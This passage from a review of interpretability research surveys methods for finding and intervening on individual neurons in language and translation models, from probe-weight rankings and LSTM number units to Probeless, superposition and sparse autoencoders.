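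In 2024, Canby and colleagues measured completeness and selectivity for several kinds of intervention and found a trade-off between the two in every method. An experiment that reports only the change in the model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret. At a minimum, researchers need to check how well a new, stronger probe can still find the property and whether probes for other properties have become worse.

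In models that write text, it is also hard to isolate the effect of an intervention. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so two runs can differ even without an intervention. Always taking the most likely word removes the randomness, but it does not show how a particular text would have read if the property had been different. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) treats the model as a set of equations with a separate term for chance. It estimates which random values could have produced the observed text, then runs the changed model with the same values, so that any difference between the texts comes from the intervention. In its experiments, common interventions had considerable side effects on the text.

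## Why researchers turned to individual neurons

Amnesic probing removes directions that can each involve every number in a vector. This kind of experiment may show that a model uses a property, but it reveals little about which parts of the vector encode it. From 2018 on, several groups tried to find out by ranking individual neurons and switching them off.

### What a whole-vector score leaves out

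Suppose linear probes predict grammatical number with 95% accuracy from the vectors of three models. In the first model, one neuron is positive for plurals and negative for singulars. In the second, 20 neurons carry copies of that signal. In the third, each of 200 neurons correlates weakly with number, and only their weighted sum is reliable. Switching off that one neuron in the first model would remove the information about number, while switching off any one neuron in the other two would have little effect, but the probes' accuracy is the same for all three.

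In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) complained that most earlier work had analysed the whole vector and neglected its individual dimensions. Sajjad and colleagues pursued this criticism in a later survey, whose first three authors had also worked on the 2018 paper. They asked whether some neurons specialise in one property, how localised the knowledge is, and how often the network repeats it.

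Both papers also suggested practical benefits. Developers could shrink a model by removing neurons that contribute little, or use the important ones to guide the design of new networks. They might also find and adjust the neurons responsible for gender, race or politeness (such as the choice between "Sie" and "du" in German). *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of gender bias. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and Google Translate rendered two sentences containing it as "he is a doctor" and "she is a nurse". A neuron that correlates with gender is not enough to correct this, because changing the neuron must also change the gender of the translation and very little else.

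### Computer vision and the sentiment neuron

For several years, researchers in computer vision had been describing what individual neurons, or units, respond to. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues questioned how important single units were, and Zhou and colleagues responded that year with experiments showing that masking a unit harmed recognition of particular object classes. In language models, Karpathy and colleagues had found neurons in 2015 that were active inside quotation marks or brackets.

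Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) provided a striking precedent in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 neurons to predict more than 82 million Amazon product reviews one byte at a time. They then used its final state to classify other reviews as positive or negative, and noticed that one neuron contributed far more than the rest. A threshold on that neuron alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons.

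The neuron also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1, the network generated favourable reviews, and at −1 it generated unfavourable ones, although some of these still contained a kind sentence. This is good evidence that the network uses the neuron. They also concluded that this one number holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment, but the two accuracies cannot establish this, because the other 4,095 neurons might hold a second copy. Sentiment was also a favourable case because it runs through a whole review and helps to predict most of its words, so a network trained only on reviews is unusually likely to learn to track it.

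### Ranking neurons by a probe's weights

Dalvi and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any labelled property. Their linguistic correlation analysis trains a linear probe on the whole vector, then looks inside the probe. A large weight, positive or negative, suggests that the neuron matters for the label in question. They trained the probe with two penalties on its weights $w$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i} \ln p(z_i \mid h_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_j |w_j| + \lambda_2 \sum_j w_j^2.$$

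The L1 penalty drives small weights to zero and so favours a few specialised neurons. The L2 penalty favours sharing weight among neurons that behave alike. Suppose two neurons always have the same value and the probe needs a combined weight of 2. Putting all the weight on one neuron gives an L1 penalty of 2 and an L2 penalty of 4. Splitting it evenly leaves the L1 penalty at 2 but lowers the L2 penalty to 2. With L1 alone, the probe may therefore put all the weight on one neuron and none on the other. An elastic net combines the two penalties.

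To turn the weights into a ranking, the method sorts the neurons for each label by the size of their weights. It then asks how many of the top neurons are needed to make up a given share of the label's total weight, and raises that share step by step. Here is an invented probe with two labels and four neurons:

| Share of total weight | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
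| Noun | 60% | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| Verb | 4% | 6% | 80% | 10% |

At any share up to 60%, nouns need only neuron 1 and verbs only neuron 3, so these two rank first. At 80%, nouns also need neuron 2, which ranks next. At 90%, verbs also need neuron 4, which ranks last.

The ranking depends on the penalties, which the researcher chooses. On English parts of speech, the probe scored 94.0% without penalties and 93.4% with both set to 0.00001, the value Dalvi and colleagues used. Raising $\lambda_1$ to 0.01 would have made the probe much sparser but cut its accuracy to 48%. The weights also depend on scale, since a neuron with small values needs a large weight to have the same effect. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and recommend rescaling all neurons first.

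### How well the ranked neurons predict the labels

Dalvi and colleagues applied the method to translation encoders and LSTM language models. They checked each ranking of neurons in two ways. In the masking test, they kept the top or bottom 10% of neurons, set the rest to zero, and ran the probe they had already trained. In the retraining test, they trained a new probe on only those neurons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the lookup column shows the accuracy from assigning each word its most frequent tag.

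| Property and model | Lookup | All neurons | Masking, top 10% | Masking, bottom 10% | Retraining, top 10% | Retraining, bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English part of speech, translation | 91.6 | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| English part of speech, language model | 91.6 | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| English semantic tags, translation | 84.2 | 90.1 | 51.5 | 16.3 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
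| German part of speech, translation | 89.3 | 93.6 | 65.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 77.1 |
| German part of speech, language model | 89.3 | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |
| French part of speech, translation | 92.8 | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| French morphology, translation | 89.5 | 88.0 | 25.2 | 17.3 | 73.5 | 65.8 |

The top neurons beat the bottom ones in every comparison, so the rankings are clearly better than arbitrary, but the masking test exaggerates the difference. With only the bottom 10% of neurons, the original probe gets 15.8% of English parts of speech right, while a new probe trained on them gets 80.6%. Those neurons held plenty of information that the original probe had not relied on. Dalvi and colleagues therefore describe the information as distributed, but unevenly.

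Using all the neurons, the English part-of-speech probe scores only 1.9 points above the lookup, which needs no network, and the French morphology probe scores 1.5 points below it. (The paper mentions only one score below the lookup, for French parts of speech in the language model, but its table also shows the French morphology score.) After retraining, the top 10% of neurons beat the lookup in only two of the twelve combinations of task and model. When a probe does no better than the lookup, it is hard to interpret its ranking of neurons. The German and semantic results are more reliable.

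Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many neurons made up a quarter of the probe's weight for each label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, the label for the end of a sentence needed fewer than ten, and names of months needed about two. The ten words that most activated one neuron were the names of nine months and "presidential". Another neuron was strongly positive for verbs like "supports" and strongly negative for past forms like "misappropriated". They concluded that networks represent closed categories, which gain few new words, in a few neurons and spread open categories across many. This may be right, but the count may also partly measure how varied each category is. There are only twelve months and many thousands of nouns, and a probe can probably recognise twelve words from fewer neurons however the network represents them.

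### Matching neurons across models

Their other method, cross-model correlation analysis, needs no labels. It assumes that if a network really needs some piece of information, a second network trained separately for the same task will develop a similar neuron. Bau and colleagues, a group with the same six members, define the score of neuron $i$ in model $m$ as

$$\text{MaxCorr}(x_i^m) = \max_{j,\; m' \neq m} \left|\rho(x_i^m, x_j^{m'})\right|,$$

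where $x_i^m$ is the list of the neuron's values over a set of words, and $\rho$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of another model $m'$. A neuron ranks highly if at least one neuron elsewhere rises and falls with it.

Dalvi and colleagues found that setting the top 50 neurons in their ranking (2.5% of the total) to zero lowered the BLEU score of translations by 15 to 20 points. Removing the bottom 50 lowered it by half a point. Rankings based on a single model, such as by how much each neuron varies, shared fewer than 10% of their top 50 neurons with this ranking, and removing their top neurons lowered the score less.

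Removing the neurons that best predicted parts of speech or semantic tags also did less damage, which suggests that translation depended more on other neurons. Many of the top neurons in the cross-model ranking followed a word's position in the sentence, and others responded to punctuation, conjunctions and determiners. The ranking can also find behaviour that nobody would have thought to label. For example, Bau and colleagues found a neuron that reacts to numbers at the start of a sentence, as in a numbered list, but not to numbers elsewhere.

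They also used SVCCA to rank directions, which are combinations of neurons, instead of single neurons. Removing the top five directions (1% of the total) lowered the BLEU score by about 15 points, while removing the top 50 neurons lowered it by 15 to 20. The paper presents this mainly as a difference between ranking methods, but it is also early evidence that single neurons may be the wrong unit of analysis.

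### Changing tense, number and gender

Bau and colleagues then tested whether they could control a translation by changing the values of individual neurons. In an English–Spanish system, they found the encoder neurons that best predicted a property of the Spanish word, such as its tense. At the relevant English word, they set those neurons to new values based on their averages for past and present, then let the decoder continue.

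Changing a single neuron turned past into present for 67% of the past-tense words and present into past for 49% of the present-tense words. Another quarter of the past-tense words lost their tense altogether. At the best setting, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points. Number changed in only 37% of cases and gender in 21%, even with five neurons each, and using more neurons for gender did not help. With a moderate change to a number neuron, "the interested parties" was translated as "la parte interesada", a correct singular, while a larger change produced "Gran útil", which is singular but means nothing like the original.

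The tense result shows that the decoder responds to the neuron. The gender result is disappointing, since gender bias was the motivating example. Bau and colleagues suspected that gender and number are spread across more neurons than tense is.

### Two neurons that carry number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, started from a behaviour, subject-verb agreement, instead of a label. Their model was an LSTM with two layers of 650 neurons, trained on Wikipedia. They switched off each neuron in turn and tested whether the model still preferred the correct verb form in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy".

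Removing either of two neurons in the upper layer greatly reduced accuracy. Without neuron 776, accuracy on sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun between the subject and the verb fell from 92.0% to 48.0%. Without neuron 988, accuracy on the reverse type ("the boy near the cars greets the guy") fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Removing either neuron had little effect on sentences whose subject was of the other number.

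The gates of the LSTM explain how a neuron can hold on to number. The content $c_t$ of a memory cell after word $t$ is

$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, \tilde{c}_t,$$

where $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new information, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate $f_t$ controls how much of the old content stays. Suppose the singular neuron writes −1 at "boy", with $i_t = 1$ and $f_t = 0$. If the gates then switch to $i_t = 0$ and $f_t = 1$, the cell still contains −1 after "near the cars", because nothing new has entered. The recorded gates followed roughly this pattern, except that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. The connections from the two neurons to the output also raised verbs of the right number and lowered the others.

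No single neuron was necessary when the verb stood next to its subject or when only adverbs such as "most probably" came between them. Lakretz and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe on all the neurons except these two. The probe predicted the subject's number well at first, but its predictions reversed at the intervening noun, because the remaining neurons were encoding the number of the latest noun. The model thus had two mechanisms, a distributed one that tracks the number of the latest noun and a localised one that stores the number of the subject.

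A probe on the whole vector would have found number without separating the two, which is perhaps the best single argument for looking at individual neurons. The study also linked the number neurons to syntax. According to *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the activation of one further neuron tracked the dependency between the main subject and its verb across various constructions. The key findings held in copies of the model trained from other starting weights. But switching off neurons one at a time can only find neurons whose role no others can fill. It missed the distributed mechanism completely, and the researchers needed a probe to find it.

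### How many neurons a property needs

Work on BERT and similar models soon raised the problem of substitutes on a larger scale. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) replaced the linear probe with one that models the vectors for each label as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with an average and a spread. If the distribution over all the neurons is Gaussian, so is the distribution over any subset of them. They could therefore get a probe for any subset by deleting the other neurons from the formula, without retraining. Their method first picks the best single neuron, then repeatedly adds the neuron that helps most in combination with those already chosen.

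Sajjad and colleagues report that two neurons in fastText's static vectors were enough for any of the morphological and syntactic properties tested, while BERT needed up to 35 for the same performance. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the elastic-net ranking to several models. According to the survey, neurons for word structure were mostly in the lower and middle layers and neurons for syntax in higher ones, and BERT spread its linguistic neurons over many more layers than XLNet did. This layer order agrees with earlier probing, but the confirmation is weak because the method is itself a linear probe.

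A 2020 study of redundancy by Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues grouped neurons whose values were highly correlated. According to the survey, 85% of the neurons across the pretrained models were redundant, and one could discard at least 92% of them for a specific task. For several tasks, a classifier using under 10% of the neurons kept more than 97% of the performance, and labelling words became up to 6.2 times faster.

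This is the clearest practical benefit of the neuron work, but it applies to classifiers that take a model's vectors as input. It doesn't mean that BERT itself could lose 92% of its neurons and still predict words. Redundancy also makes it harder to identify which neurons matter for a property. If ten neurons carry much the same signal, ten rankings can each put a different one first, and all of them will predict the property equally well.

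### Rankings and the probes behind them

The older doubts about probes also apply to neuron studies. The elastic-net and Gaussian methods both need labels and controls. Sajjad and colleagues mention that some neuron studies used control tasks or randomly initialised neurons for this purpose.

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) also pointed out that a good probe can score well even when its ranking of neurons is bad. Researchers usually ranked neurons with a probe and then judged the ranking by the same probe's accuracy on the top neurons. To separate the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking, Antverg and Belinkov tested each probe with the other's ranking, as well as with random and reversed rankings. They ran these tests on multilingual BERT for 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

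In almost half of the combinations, proper rankings did better than random ones and random ones did better than reversed ones, as one would hope. In the others, one probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its own best neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe was the one that did better, and sometimes it failed because the neurons' values were not bell-shaped. Its lower selectivity suggests that part of its accuracy came from memorising words. With few neurons, the linear probe did better using the Gaussian probe's ranking than its own.

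Antverg and Belinkov also proposed a ranking that needs labels but no probe, called Probeless. If $q(z)$ is the average vector of all words with label $z$, the score of each neuron for a property with two labels is

$$r = |q(z) - q(z')|,$$

the gap between its two averages. With more labels, one adds up the gaps between all pairs.

They then compared the rankings by intervening in the model. Setting neurons to zero achieved little. In most cases, 200 to 400 of the 768 neurons could go without any change in BERT's output, and when errors did appear, BERT mostly predicted common words like "and" or, later, punctuation. So they moved the top neurons towards the average of the other label instead:

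$$h' = h + \alpha \, \big(q(z') - q(z)\big),$$

with a separate $\alpha$ for each neuron, largest for the highest-ranked. A success was an output with the same dictionary form but a different value of the property, such as "made" for "makes".

For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the values of the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking produced such a change in 37% of cases and errors overall in 49%. Setting the same neurons to zero produced errors in only 1% of cases, none of which was such a change. Probeless usually beat both probe-based rankings in these interventions, and with fewer neurons, although it had done worse in the probing tests. For Spanish number at layer 12, it produced the change in 40% of cases with 80 neurons, compared with 23% for the linear ranking with 150 neurons and 16% for the Gaussian ranking with 140.

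Antverg and Belinkov concluded that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses. Their broader claim that the most predictive neurons need not be the most used seems right and agrees with the translation experiments. Their evidence that Probeless outperforms other methods is less convincing. Probeless ranks neurons by the gap between two averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same gap, so the neurons Probeless selects move furthest. This is close to the circularity they criticise in other work. The changes were also extreme. The intervention moved the top neuron by eight times the gap, which probably produced many vectors unlike any that BERT normally computes.

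Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, showed that the usual accuracy test is a poor way to judge methods for ranking neurons. On yes-or-no questions about parts of speech in BERT, a probe using 100 randomly chosen neurons was right 92% of the time, compared with 98% for neurons chosen by the best ranking. They proposed judging each method by its agreement with other methods instead. The Probeless method agreed most with the others, and the Gaussian method agreed least.

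Some methods agreed substantially, with Probeless and the elastic-net ranking sharing up to 66% of their top neurons. Ranking with an L2 penalty alone shared at most 29% with any other method, although it also uses a linear probe. Agreement is also a doubtful measure of correctness, because methods can be wrong in the same way. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could score higher than a better one by agreeing with each other.

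### When properties share neurons

All these rankings assume that a property has its own neuron or small group of neurons. In the rotation example, this assumption failed even though the layer had only two properties and two neurons. Rotating the layer back gave each property its own neuron, but no rotation can do that when a network has to represent more properties than it has neurons. This arrangement is called superposition.

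A hypothetical network uses two neurons to represent three properties: being a month, a negation or a numeral. It gives each property a direction as far from the other two as possible. The scores below are the dot products of a word's vector with each direction.

| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Month score | Negation score | Numeral score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
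| never | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 51 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Each word gets a positive score only for its own property, so a linear probe can find all three. This works because the properties rarely occur together. A word with all three would have the vector (0, 0), and the information would be lost.

A neuron ranking for months would correctly put neuron 1 first. But neuron 1 also changes for negations and numerals, and setting it to zero would alter all three. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Superposition is therefore a bigger problem for neuron rankings than for the whole-vector probes they were meant to improve on. Fan and colleagues concede that none of the six methods they compared explicitly looks for superposition.

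A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions without labels. It is a small network that learns to reproduce a model's vectors $h$ by way of a longer list of numbers $f$, called features:

$$f = \max(0,\, W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

so the autoencoder has to copy each vector closely while keeping most of its features at zero. In the example, it could learn three features whose weights are the three directions. "April" would get the scores 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and after the negative ones became zero, only the month feature would remain. Fan and colleagues cite work from 2023 by Bricken and colleagues, who used a sparse autoencoder in this way to disentangle polysemantic neurons in a language model.

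The method shares some problems with earlier ones. It needs no labels for training, but someone still has to work out what each feature means. Researchers choose the number of features and the strength of the penalty, as they choose the penalties on a probe, and these choices affect which features appear. A feature that matches a property may have no effect on the model's output, so researchers have to test it with an intervention, as they do with a neuron.

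In 2025, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared classifiers trained on these features with ordinary probes under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. Features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, also in 2025, found that features were worse at detecting concepts than the difference between two average vectors. Probeless uses the same difference to rank individual neurons, while *AxBench* uses the whole vector as a direction. Someone who already has labels for a property therefore has little reason to prefer features to a simple probe. The comparisons are weaker evidence on whether features help find properties that nobody has labelled.
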